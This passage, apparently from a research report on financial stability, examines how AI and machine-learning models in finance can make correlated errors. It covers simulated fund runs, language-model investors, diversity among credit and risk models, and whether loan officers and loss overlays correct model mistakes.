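A program also acts at random some of the time to discover better actions. It does so in nearly every round at first, but in fewer than 1% of rounds by the end of the 500,000 training rounds. With no risk of default, the 30 programs coordinated perfectly, all redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher.

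Anand and colleagues then made θ the probability that the fund pays out. An investor who stays gets either the earlier payoff divided by θ or nothing, so the average payoff is the same. In theory, investors who care only about the average should behave as before. But the Q-learning programs now all redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying pays more on average even during a full run.

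If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, an investor gets $2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, for an average of $1.60. If a program's estimate of the value of staying starts at $1.60, five defaults in a row reduce it to $0.94, below the certain $1 from redeeming. Five in a row happen by chance only about once in 3,000 attempts, but training is long enough for this to occur. A default also affects everyone who stayed, so the programs' estimates fall together. Once the others redeem, staying pays an average of only $1.05, and a few extra defaults are enough to keep the estimate below $1. Staying at random could correct the estimate, but the programs make random choices less often as training goes on.

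Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided all stove lids, even cold ones. In this report's terms, the programs make correlated errors, since they all undervalue staying in the fund at the same time, and a joint reaction makes those errors worse. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts the fund's investors, who coordinate on an outcome that leaves all of them worse off, with pricing algorithms in other studies, which learn to keep prices high together and benefit from it.

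The size of the effect depends on the payoffs and on how the programs learn. When Anand and colleagues let investors recover $0.75 per dollar in a default and kept the average return the same, the programs stopped redeeming in the range where staying was always better. Programs that gave less weight to the latest payoff took longer to drift into a run. When redeeming also became risky, because the fund could run out of money, the run extended to a θ of about 0.95. A real trading firm would probably test its program on cases where the right answer is known and might notice the bias, but only if it looked for it.

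### Why the studies disagree about language models

Anand and colleagues' language-model investors were 30 separate runs of DeepSeek's R1 model, all with the same instructions. Default risk hardly affected the runs' decisions, because they worked out average payoffs from the description and did not learn from bad luck. They agreed completely when θ was very low or very high, but in the middle range some redeemed and others stayed.

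The runs that stayed and the runs that redeemed differed in their assumptions about other investors. Runs that assumed everyone would settle on the better outcome stayed. Runs that assumed each investor was equally likely to stay or redeem, or that planned for the worst, redeemed. Poor arithmetic does not explain the split. At a θ of 0.55, staying breaks even if 13.3 other investors redeem, and the figure in the models' written reasoning averaged 13.6.

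This differs from the finding by Ross and colleagues that even models from different companies behaved alike, partly because the two studies measured different things. Ross and colleagues averaged five attempts before comparing models, which removes much of the randomness in their behaviour, while Anand and colleagues counted individual decisions. Suppose two models each redeem 30% of the time in one scenario and 70% in another. Averaged over many attempts, their behaviour is perfectly correlated across scenarios. But if 30 investors each run one of the models once, some will redeem and others will not in both scenarios.

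The tasks also differed. A trader who sees a share worth $120 selling for $100 has an obvious reason to buy. In the middle range of the fund game, the right answer depends on what others will do, and the instructions gave no basis for predicting that.

When each investor received its own private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, all 30 runs adopted the same kind of rule, redeeming only if the estimate fell below a threshold. Although their reasoning had become more alike, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed at a θ of 0.55 because their estimates differed. If all 30 had received the same wrong estimate, this rule could have led them all to the wrong choice, as the misleading comments did in the market.

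When Anand and colleagues described the game without mentioning money or funds, the model redeemed in fewer runs. Language models may therefore act alike when a situation has a clear answer or they all receive the same cue, and differently otherwise. Neither study tested this directly. A fair test would give several models both tasks and compare individual decisions as well as averages. Anand and colleagues used only one language model, so their results can't show how different models would coordinate.

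### An estimate from US fund holdings

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, looked for signs of AI in real portfolios. They used the quarterly holdings reports of 10,957 large US investment managers from 2013 to 2024. They scored the similarity of two portfolios from 0, if they have no holdings in common, to 1, if they hold the same shares in the same proportions. Among managers with at least $500 million, the average score rose from 0.089 before late 2016, when they say the AI period began, to 0.100 between then and 2022.

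The rise is statistically significant but small, and AI may not be the cause. Index funds also grew in these years, and a few technology companies came to make up a larger share of investors' portfolios. Meng and Chen adjust for both and try to isolate AI's effect by comparing managers who seemed more or less likely to adopt it, but they call the result suggestive.

Their headline figure is that AI adoption makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. They did not observe this in actual losses. It comes from a formula in which each loss causes a further loss, r times as large, which causes another in turn:

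total loss = first loss / (1 − r)

The value of r is the share of investors using AI (0.70) times the correlation of their signals (0.60) times a feedback term (0.28), divided by how far a trade moves the price. A loss of $100 grows to $118 when r is 0.15 and to $154 when r is 0.35. The feedback term measures how much a wrong price changes the asset's true value. Meng and Chen estimate it from how long gaps between prices and analysts' valuations last, but acknowledge that such gaps may also persist because investors learn slowly. If the true feedback were zero, the formula would give no amplification.

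The formula also makes amplification larger when trades move prices less, because the price effect is in the denominator. One would expect the opposite in a forced sale like that of August 2007.

Meng and Chen also found that returns varied 1.08 times as much among AI-using managers in turbulent quarters as in calm ones, compared with 1.41 times as much among other managers. They take this as a sign that AI users err together in both calm and turbulent periods. However, the sample contains few turbulent quarters, and they calculated returns from quarterly holdings. A fund that sold in early August 2007 and bought everything back by the end of September would have shown no change in such data.

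## Whether diversity among models helps

Large banks in the euro area seem mostly to build their own credit-scoring models, but they often run them on computers rented from cloud companies. Official surveys of AI in finance contain much more information about these shared suppliers than about whether the models make the same mistakes.

### How much diversity exists

In 2025 supervisors at the ECB held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that nine had developed their scoring models in-house, often with outside data or open-source code. None used generative AI to score borrowers. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, add that the banks mainly used models based on decision trees, and warn against generalizing from a small sample. These banks built separate models with similar methods, but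 the workshops did not compare the models' predictions.

Outside suppliers matter more when all uses of AI are counted. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* that three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. It also reported that only 24% of firms said they understood the outside systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. About 100 firms completed the survey, and all the answers are self-reported.

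These figures show how many firms could lose a service at the same time, which can happen without any wrong prediction. Cecchetti and colleagues cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled millions of Windows computers. In June 2026, a US export-control order led the provider of two advanced AI models to cut off European users abruptly, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

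Lenders that share a supplier do not necessarily make the same errors. Suppose banks A and B rent computers from the same cloud company but have very different credit models. An outage would stop both, but in a recession they might misjudge different borrowers. Banks C and D use different cloud companies, but both fitted their models to the same credit bureau's records from the same years of growth. A survey of cloud suppliers would flag A and B, though C and D are more likely to make the same bad loans.

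The ECB's latest study of the subject, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), also concentrates on suppliers. According to EconoTimes' summary, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), firms that use AI for different tasks can still share a risk if they depend on the same few providers. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists this dependence as an operational risk, alongside cyberattacks.

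### Ways to make models differ

The simplest way to make models err differently is to train them differently. In 2021, Raphael Gontijo-Lopes, Yann Dauphin and Ekin Cubuk compared pairs of image classifiers. Some pairs differed only in their random starting point, while others differed in design, training method or training data. The more the training differed, the less the models' errors overlapped. Two very different models, each about 76.5% accurate, reached 83.4% when combined. Adding a much weaker model to a strong one could also improve accuracy.

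For lenders, this suggests that a model fitted to bank account transactions would add more diversity than a second model fitted to credit bureau records. But the gain in accuracy came from combining models. Two lenders that each use a different model don't become more accurate, though they may share fewer mistakes.

Researchers can also train models to disagree, using methods published in 2022 by Matteo Pagliardini and colleagues and, separately, by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn. Suppose that in years of growth, almost everyone with a steady employer also has a long record of paying on time. A model can predict repayment from either feature, and the data give no reason to prefer one. These methods train several models that all fit the old data but give different answers on new, unlabelled cases, such as people with a good payment record who work for a failing hotel chain. Lee and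 colleagues then use a few labelled new cases to choose between the models.

Such methods suit lending because lenders receive applications made during a recession long before they see the defaults. However, models that disagree can all be wrong, and a lender still has to wait for some outcomes before it can choose among them. If every lender then chose the same model, the diversity would disappear.

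A third method is to make some decisions at random. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 for including some randomness when machine learning is used to allocate scarce resources. Suppose the models at ten lenders all wrongly reject the same applicant, but each lender approves a random 2% of the people its model rejects. If she applies to all ten, she has an 18% chance of at least one loan, because the lenders' random choices are independent even if their models are identical.

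A lender can also use random approvals to check whether the applicants its model rejects are still too risky to lend to. A lender that rejects 10,000 applicants would approve 200 of them at random. If 15% of these borrowers default, at a loss of $10,000 each, and the rest earn the lender $1,000 each, the loans cost it $130,000 overall. In return, it learns the default rate among rejected applicants to within about five percentage points. The lender might well judge this worthwhile in normal times, but it might be least willing to pay for it in a recession, when the information is most valuable.

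### Several models from one data set

Cohen and colleagues asked whether k decision-makers who share one data set can avoid joint failures almost as well as if each had its own. They define a joint failure as all k models being wrong about the same applicant. A training procedure is robust for an applicant if the probability of joint failure is below a chosen limit and each model remains accurate overall. The probability covers both the random draw of the training data and random choices made during training.

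Their main result relies on a kind of stability. Suppose a lender fixes the random choices in training and trains the model again on a fresh sample of loans. The procedure is stable if the new model gives the same answer for any given applicant with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. Let q be the chance that a single model misjudges the applicant. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples:

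chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

Under this kind of stability, each set of random choices has a usual answer for the applicant. A set whose usual answer is wrong must be wrong on at least half of all samples, so if the average error is q, at most a share 2q of the sets have a wrong usual answer. On most samples, at most a share √ρ of the sets depart from their usual answer. Each new training run on such a sample therefore has at most a 2q + √ρ chance of being wrong. Because the runs make their random choices independently, the chance that k runs are all wrong is at most (2q + √ρ)^k.

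With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, the probability of joint failure is at most 4% for two models and 0.03% for five. These limits hold for at least 90% of samples. By comparison, the probability that five models would all fail is 0.00003% if each were trained on a separate sample of the original size.

Stability also requires much more data. With the procedure that Cohen and colleagues cite, halving ρ can take eight times as much data, or sixteen times if none of the models under consideration is perfectly accurate. They conclude that splitting the data between the models is usually better unless a firm needs stability for another reason. They also cite an earlier result that, for a fixed amount of data, two models trained on separate halves can have a smaller upper limit on joint failure than one model trained on all the data and used twice, even though each of the two may be less accurate.

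These guarantees assume that new applicants come from the same population as the training data, which is not true in a regime shift. The main result also does not cover applicants whom a single model would misjudge more than half the time, and there may be many of them in a new regime. Stability could make matters worse for these applicants, because a stable procedure that is usually wrong about someone will be wrong consistently.

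The theory also assumes that each applicant has one correct answer. In lending, two people with identical records can have different outcomes by chance; one may repay while the other defaults. Cohen and colleagues note that this chance, common to all the models, can itself make them fail together.

An appendix to their paper shows when a common supplier can lead to common errors. Suppose three lenders adapt a vendor's base model. There is a 90% chance that the base model turns out well, in which case each adapted version misjudges a certain type of applicant 5% of the time. If it turns out badly, each version misjudges them 55% of the time. Each lender's average error rate is 10%. All three lenders would be wrong together 0.1% of the time if their base models were trained separately, but 1.7% of the time if they shared one. A regulator would therefore learn more by asking which firms build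 on the same base model than which firms rent the same computers.

### Insurers that share risk models

In work first published in 2019, Torsten Heinrich, Juan Sabuco and J. Doyne Farmer simulated an insurance industry to test the effect of diversity among risk models. EU rules require insurers to use approved risk models, and only a few companies supply models of catastrophes such as hurricanes. The economists compared industries that used one to four risk models, each of which underestimated the danger in a different region.

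With too few models, more insurers went bankrupt, more claims went unpaid, and profits across the industry were lower. Reinsurance, in which insurers pass part of their risk to other companies, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Suppose 20 insurers cover four regions where catastrophes are equally likely, and each insurer's model underestimates the risk in one region. If all 20 use the same model, one catastrophe in four endangers all of them. If five insurers use each of four models, and each model underestimates a different region, every catastrophe endangers five. Both cases average five endangered insurers per catastrophe, but in the second, 15 healthy insurers remain to take on new customers.

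The simulation assumes that the four models underestimate different regions. Real vendors might all underestimate the same region, for example if they use the same weather records and the climate has since changed. Adding vendors would then not have this benefit.

### Farms that share fertilizer models

Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, estimates how much diversity among models reduces accuracy and what benefits it might bring. The study covers five types of cereal farming in Morocco. If every farm uses the same model and that model recommends too much nitrogen, the errors add up across the country instead of cancelling out.

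Each model's error has a part common to all the farms that use it and a part specific to each farm. If the available models were equally accurate, with an average squared error of r, the total loss would be approximately:

total loss = (r / 2) × (1 + λ × ρ × H)

ρ is the common share of the error, unrelated to the ρ in the stability result, and λ sets how harmful errors are when they add up across farms. H, the sum of the squares of each model's share of farms, measures concentration. It is 1 if every farm uses the same model and 0.5 if two models each serve half of the farms.

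In the central case, where ρ is 0.25 and λ is 20, one shared model gives a loss of 3r. An even split between two equally accurate models reduces the loss by 42%, to 1.75r. But according to the study's threshold formula, the second-best model's error was about 18% larger than the best model's for silage maize and 117% larger for irrigated wheat.

Belgaid therefore looked for the mixture of the three best models that minimized total loss while keeping average error no more than 10% above the best model's.

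| | Silage maize | Irrigated wheat | All five systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of farms using the best model | 57% | 92% | 57% to 92% |
| Reduction in modelled social loss | 42% | 11% | 11% to 42%, average 19% |
| Reduction if the models' common errors have a correlation of 0.5 | | | 1% to 16% |
| Reduction if that correlation is 0.95 or higher | | | Almost none |

Splitting farms equally among the three models would also have reduced the modelled loss, but it would have raised the average error by 23% to 99%. A little diversity can therefore help even if the alternative models are clearly worse.

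The size of the gain depends heavily on numbers that Belgaid chose as illustrations. With λ at 20 and ρ at 0.25, the shared loss under a single model is five times the farms' individual losses. If λ were zero, there would be no reason to diversify. Belgaid varied these numbers and the accuracy limit and found some gain in 69% of 600 cases, but that percentage depends on which cases he included. The data do not show how far the models' common errors overlap. The models also learned to reproduce an existing tool's recommendations, so the results are not direct evidence about harvests or pollution.

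### When safer banks make a crisis more likely

A farmer has no reason to use a less accurate model for the benefit of other farms. The economist Wolf Wagner described a similar problem in banking in 2010. A bank that spreads its money over more kinds of asset is less likely to fail, but if all banks do this, they end up with similar assets and fail together.

Suppose two assets each lose between 0% and 20% of their value in a bad year. Every loss in that range is equally likely, and the two losses are independent. Each of two banks fails if it loses more than 15%.

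| | Each bank holds a different asset | Each holds 75% of one asset and 25% of the other, in opposite proportions | Both hold half of each asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 25% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Exactly one bank fails | 37.5% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Both banks fail | 6.25% | 8.3% | 12.5% |

When two banks diversify fully, each bank's risk halves, but the risk that both fail doubles. They then hold the same portfolio, so the same losses bring down both. A supervisor who examined each bank separately would still approve of the diversification, because each bank's own risk has fallen.

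Which of the three arrangements is best depends on how much more a joint failure costs society than a single failure. If it costs less than four times as much, holding half of each asset is best. Between four and ten times, the uneven mixture is best. Above ten times, the banks should hold entirely different assets. Nicholas Beale and colleagues showed more generally in 2011 that society can be better off if banks differ when costs rise faster than the number of failures, even though each bank would be safer if it diversified fully.

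The same applies to banks' models. A bank can reduce its own errors by averaging the scores of every vendor on the market. If all its rivals do the same, they all end up using the same score, which has the benefits and dangers of the shared ensemble described in the theory of shared errors. A possible compromise, shown in the middle column of the table, is for each bank to consult several models but give the most weight to a different one from its rivals. This works only if the models' errors are at least partly independent.

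### What diversity costs and where it fails

Buying models from different vendors does little to ensure that they make different errors. Among the trading models that Ross and colleagues tested, sharing a provider made no significant difference to how similarly they behaved. Belgaid's results show that most or all of the gain from using several models can disappear when their errors overlap.

A weaker model also costs a lender money every year, while its benefit may come only in a crisis. Suppose replacing its most accurate model with a different one costs a lender an extra 0.2% of its loan book each year. If the country is in crisis one year in 43, as in the typical OECD country, the cost adds up to 8.4% of the loan book over the 42 ordinary years. The new model would have to prevent losses at least that large in the crisis. Some of those savings might go to other lenders or to borrowers,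 so the lender could reasonably refuse to switch even if society would gain.

This objection matters less if the second model is nearly as accurate as the first, or if a regulator needs only a few lenders to use it. In the fertilizer study, assigning just 8% of irrigated wheat farms to weaker models produced the whole 11% gain.

The hardest problem is conditions for which no lender has data. Different models may still give different predictions, and one may turn out right, but nobody can tell in advance which one. A lender that doubts all the models may stop lending, as many did in March 2020.

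Even so, when lenders' guesses differ, some lenders keep learning about borrowers whom others reject, though those who guess wrong may lose money. But different models offer little protection when lenders cut lending because they have lost funding or must meet the same capital rule.

### What regulators require and propose

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to assess the risks of using outside technology suppliers. KPMG's *Innovation drive* reports that an ECB official reminded banks that this requirement covers generative AI. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats*, the ECB also requires large banks to submit plans for resisting cyberattacks, and one of three short-term priorities is checking how well they manage suppliers.

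Supervisors have recently put more pressure on financial firms over AI. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and the ECB are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, while US regulators are asking whether banks use Chinese models and can control autonomous systems. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, has proposed 12 principles for governing AI and managing its risks in financial firms, according to the Spanish research foundation Funcas (2026).

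Other proposals go further. Weistroffer calls for better data on AI use, stronger oversight of critical suppliers and changes to market safeguards. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest adjusting capital and liquidity requirements, strengthening the rules that halt trading in a crash, and labelling financial products that use AI. They also want AI providers and users to bear some of the losses they cause. Higher capital requirements and trading halts could limit the damage from a joint failure even if the models remain alike.

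Most of the requirements on suppliers aim to keep services running. For instance, one bank in the ECB's workshops keeps models from separate outside providers alongside its own in case one stops working. This protects against an outage, but it would not help if all the models rejected the same sound borrowers. Meanwhile, bank supervisors have encouraged banks to produce more similar risk estimates.

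Supervisors are well placed to run the missing test, which would compare several banks' models on the same borrowers before and during a recession. The Basel Committee already compared 32 banks' ratings of the same borrowers in 2013. Each bank would have to use a version of its model fitted only to earlier loans, because a model fitted to data from the recession would look safer than it was.

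## Whether human judgment is a buffer

Staff at a lender can correct a model in three ways, each suited to a different kind of error: they can gather soft information, override individual decisions or apply an overlay to a whole portfolio.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default. A recession raises the chance to 11% for the 500 who work in hotels and leaves it at 3% for the 500 who work in hospitals. A manager could apply an overlay that raises every estimate to 7%. The bank would then expect the right number of defaults, 70, but charge the hotel workers too little and the hospital workers too much. Separate overlays for the two groups would fix that. Someone has to collect soft information to find out which hotel workers will keep their jobs, and that information affects a loan only if an officer can decide the case or override the model.

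When every lender's model is too optimistic, an overlay is the fastest remedy, because one manager can correct thousands of estimates in a day. But managers at rival banks read the same economic news, so their overlays may also contain the same mistakes. Soft information takes longer to collect but is more likely to differ between lenders.

### Relationship lending in Italy

In relationship lending, a bank learns about a borrower through repeated contact and uses that knowledge in later decisions. Transaction lending treats each loan separately and relies mainly on hard information. *Relationship and Transaction Lending in a Crisis* (Bolton, Freixas and colleagues, 2016) compares the two using Italian credit records for 179 banks and about 72,500 firms, with the second quarter of 2007 as the good period and the first quarter of 2010 as the bad one.

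The records did not show what loan officers knew, so the economists used distance as a proxy. They counted a bank as a relationship lender to firms based in the province of its headquarters, and as a transaction lender to all other firms. Because the same bank could be both, they could adjust for the condition of each bank and each firm in each period, so a bank's lost funding or a firm's weaker demand for credit cannot easily explain the results.

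In the good period, transaction lenders charged 0.08 percentage points less than relationship lenders. In the crisis they charged 0.12 points more, and relationship lenders' supply of credit rose by 3% relative to that of transaction lenders.

A firm that used a €1 million credit line from a relationship lender would therefore pay about €800 a year extra in good times and save €1,200 a year in a crisis. Over eight good years and two crisis years, it would pay €6,400 extra and save €2,400. The savings do not cover the extra cost, so the arrangement makes sense only if the firm also gains from being able to keep borrowing.

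About 1% of firms defaulted in the six quarters after Lehman Brothers failed, and the risk was about 0.3 percentage points higher for a firm with only transaction loans than for one with only relationship loans. This difference remained after adjusting for credit scores, firm size and credit history. Relationship lenders may have helped sound firms survive, or they may have chosen better firms to begin with. Either would require good information, and the interest rates they charged before the crisis did seem to reflect later defaults more accurately than transaction lenders' rates did.

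A bank can also hide losses by lending more to a failing firm. Bolton and colleagues limited this problem by counting a firm as in default as soon as any of its banks reported a default. Distance is still an imperfect measure of how well a bank knows a firm, since a bank might favour its home province in a crisis to protect its local reputation. But when the economists looked at each firm's main bank instead of distance, they found that the main bank also reduced the relative cost of credit in the crisis.

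The banks that specialized in relationship lending held more capital than those that specialized in transaction lending, 9.0% compared with about 8.5%. In the economists' theory, a relationship bank needs this spare capital to keep lending in bad times, and its customers pay for it through higher rates in good times. An officer's knowledge of a borrower does little to help that borrower if the bank doesn't have enough capital to make the loan.

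### Relationship banks in 21 countries

Beck, Degryse and colleagues (2018), in *When Arm's Length Is Too Far*, identified relationship lenders using interviews that former bankers conducted with 397 bank chief executives in 21 countries in emerging Europe. They classed a bank as a relationship bank if it considered relationships "very important" in lending to small and medium-sized businesses, as about 60% did. They then mapped 38,310 branches and matched them to surveys of 14,100 firms, about half from the credit boom of 2005 and half from the downturn of 2008–09.

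The economists counted a firm as credit-constrained if a bank had rejected it, or if it needed a loan but had not applied because it expected rejection or unacceptable terms. Firms near relationship banks were no less likely than others to be constrained in 2005, but much less likely in 2008–09. A firm's chance of being constrained was 26 percentage points lower if relationship banks owned 80% of the branches in its town instead of 20%. The average across all firms was 40%.

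Young firms, small firms and firms with few physical assets to offer as collateral benefited most. Banks can learn least about these firms from hard information. The benefit was also concentrated among relatively safe firms and came with higher investment and growth, so the banks were probably not just propping up failing customers.

The effect looks much larger than the 3% difference in Italy, but one study measures access to credit and the other measures the size of existing loans. Beck and colleagues could not see which bank lent to which firm, and towns that attract relationship banks may differ in other ways. Chief executives may also describe their own banks too favorably. As a check, the economists examined loan records from Armenia, where the self-described relationship banks did have longer relationships with customers and asked for collateral less often.

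Banking relationships can also protect firms from lending cuts that have nothing to do with models. Beck and colleagues cite a study of Portugal, where banks that had relied on borrowing from other banks cut lending most in the crisis. Firms with strong banking relationships partly escaped these cuts.

Neither the Italian study nor the 21-country study recorded which lenders used scoring models. They are good evidence that relationship lenders kept lending in a crisis, but they can't show how often loan officers corrected a model's mistakes.

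### Giving lenders a slider

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested such corrections directly in a randomized trial on a credit-scoring platform for suppliers that sell on credit. The platform uses a neural network to predict whether each customer will pay on time, and it recommends a credit limit. The researchers gave a random half of 428 suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit to reflect their own expertise and private information.

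Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among these suppliers than among the others.

The whole gain came from private companies that had neither public accounts nor social media pages. For private companies with social media pages, the model alone did as well as the model combined with human judgment. Judgment made payment worse among customers with many competing suppliers, perhaps because suppliers offered them generous limits to win business. But orders rose much more at suppliers with the slider, so the extra risk may have been worth taking.

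When several suppliers in the trial adjusted the limit for the same customer in the same month, the standard deviation of their adjustments was more than three times the average adjustment. Costello and colleagues conclude that the suppliers were not all reacting to the same public information. But some of the spread could be random, and the average may be small because increases and cuts offset each other. The spread is also only indirect evidence about shared errors, since the trial did not test whether the suppliers' errors became less correlated.

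### Loan officers against models

Other evidence favours algorithms. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized experiment at a large US car lender. Loans assessed by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans assessed by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. A recession makes more applicants risky, so it could add to the cases that people handle badly.

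The two experiments tested different things. The suppliers started from a model's recommendation and adjusted it when they had additional information, whereas the car lender compared two separate ways of assessing loans. At the car lender, people also did worst near thresholds where their own interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

How a lender asks its staff to use a model also affects their decisions. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

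### A lender that brought people back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, and a model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped interest rates. The model had been able to charge risky borrowers more, but under the cap it rejected so many applicants that the business could hardly grow. The company kept the model but hired new loan officers to make the final decisions.

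The model now uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer reads its report, meets the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. Officers often override the model. In 2024, it had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans they approved.

Chen and colleagues measured the officers' effect by comparing the profit on each approved loan with the profit the company would have made on the model's terms. On average, the officers reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The median effect was close to zero, and they improved on the model in 52% of cases. The comparison relies on a hypothetical profit from following the model, and it leaves out any losses that officers avoided by rejecting people whom the model would have accepted.

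Officers did better when their notes contained soft information, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments or why a customer was suing the business. They did worse when they knew the borrower personally, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target. They also did worse with complicated applications and unfamiliar industries, and, to a smaller extent, when they were tired. Together, the measures of complexity and tiredness explained more of the variation in results than the measures of soft information and poor incentives combined.

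Here, people kept credit available after a change in conditions made a model too restrictive, and on average this cost the lender little. But the change was a new rule, not a sudden increase in borrowers' risk. The study covers loans from a single year and does not compare a recession with normal times. The slider trial began in December 2018 and lasted only about two months, so it did not cover a downturn either.

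In Khoei's study of US car loans, the closest evidence from a downturn, loans reviewed by a person outperformed automatically approved ones after the pandemic began. This seems to conflict with the experiment at the other car lender, possibly because the experiment measures how well people do when a model works, while Khoei's comparison covers a time when the models' data were out of date.

### Overlays during the pandemic

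Overlays matter most in banks' estimates of future losses. Under IFRS 9, an accounting standard that took effect in 2018, a bank must set money aside for losses it expects on its loans. A typical estimate multiplies the PD by the loss given default and the amount owed. If hotels owe a bank €500 million, their PD is 2% and the loss given default is 40%, the bank sets aside €4 million. A manager who doubles the PD with an overlay raises the amount to €8 million. The extra €4 million immediately reduces the bank's profit, and thus its capital.

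Such an overlay prepares a bank for losses but can't undo the loans that cause them. If the bank is short of capital, an overlay in the middle of a recession may lead it to lend less, so correct judgment can contribute to a joint reaction.

The pandemic pushed banks' loss models outside the conditions they were built for, according to *Main takeaways from the IFRS 9 monitoring report* (2022) by the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that monitors how banks apply IFRS 9. Banks responded by using more overlays. Supervisors at the ECB wrote in 2023 that banks had since used them for other new risks that models do not easily capture. The supervisors welcomed overlays based on sound analysis.

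Most overlays were small compared with the errors they might have to correct. In *Financial reporting of European banks*, a survey by the audit firm Forvis Mazars, overlays made up 16% of loss allowances at the end of 2021, 12% at the end of 2023 and 10% at the end of 2024. An overlay that makes up 16% of the total allowance raises the model's own figure by about 19%. If a model predicts only half of the true losses, the overlay would have to make up 50% of the total. But overlays for particular industries can be much larger than these averages.

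The banks whose models had barely reacted to the pandemic needed overlays most, but in many cases their overlays added less than about 10% to expected losses. The EBA doubted that this made up for the models' slow response. It also found that some banks' judgments had the opposite effect, because they smoothed their forecasts of economic growth, kept using forecasts from before the pandemic, or changed their scenarios in ways that reduced the effect of the worst case.

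### Were the overlays accurate?

The nearest evidence is what banks did next. Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks in the context of Covid-19* (2021) reports that loss allowances at a group of European banks rose by 28% on average in 2020. In the first half of 2021, the average new charge for losses fell by 86%, and nine of the 26 banks reduced their allowances by enough to book a profit. Those nine included most of the banks whose charges had risen fastest in 2020.

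This suggests that banks set aside too much in 2020, but the figures combine model estimates with managers' overlays. Government relief also prevented many defaults, so a forecast that was reasonable in April 2020 could look excessive a year later.

Banks could learn more by checking old overlays against later losses, but few seem to have done this thoroughly. The EBA's *IFRS 9 Implementation by EU Institutions* (2023), which covers 37 banks, found that many still set overlays by judgment alone, which may introduce bias. Some banks had not tested any part of their loss estimates against actual outcomes, and those that had often left their models unchanged when the results were poor.

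The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) repeated an earlier review of the same 53 banks. Banco de España, Spain's central bank, reports that the banks had become better at including new kinds of risk in their expected losses. Their forecasts may still be inaccurate despite the better methods, and won't be properly tested until the next recession.

### Better ratings for the same borrowers

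Discretion also lets a bank understate losses. *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model* (Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues, 2022) examines how German banks prepared for IFRS 9 from 2016 onwards. Under this standard, banks sort loans into three stages. A new loan starts in stage 1, where the bank sets aside money only for losses expected over the next year. If the loan's risk rises significantly, it moves to stage 2, and the bank must cover losses expected over the rest of the loan's life. This increases the amount set aside about eightfold on average. Stage 3 is for loans that have already gone bad.

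Some German banks had to adopt the standard, while others stayed on local accounting rules. The economists compared both groups' ratings of the same borrowers, as Haselmann and his co-authors had done for capital requirements. As they prepared for the standard, the adopting banks became 7.27 percentage points less likely than the others to give a borrower a rating that would put its loan in stage 2. This reduced the intended effect of the new rules by about 24%.

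The difference was largest around the lowest investment-grade rating. Loans at or above that rating stay in stage 1 even if their risk rises, so avoiding a downgrade below it saves the most money. The economists also found larger differences for longer loans and smaller ones at well-capitalized banks. They could not observe anyone's motives, but honest disagreements about risk would be unlikely to cluster where a better rating saves the most money.

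These banks were 11.2 percentage points more likely than the others to end relationships with stage 1 borrowers at high risk of a downgrade. That made their loans safer but reduced credit for firms near the threshold. If such banks enter a recession with provisions that are too low, they must cover the actual losses and the earlier shortfall at the same time. Human discretion would then have added to an error that many banks share, because they all had the same reason to be optimistic.

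### Why people may fail along with the models

Allen Berger and Gregory Udell argued in 2004 that loan officers get worse at recognizing bad loans as the bank's last wave of losses recedes, because experienced staff leave and those who remain get out of practice. Records of US banks from 1980 to 2000 supported the idea. A team that has seen ten good years therefore lacks much the same evidence as a model fitted to those years. If banks had their losses at different times, some would still have loan officers with recent experience of bad loans when others did not. But one recession can cause losses at every bank in the same year, so loan officers' skills may later decline at all of them at the same time.

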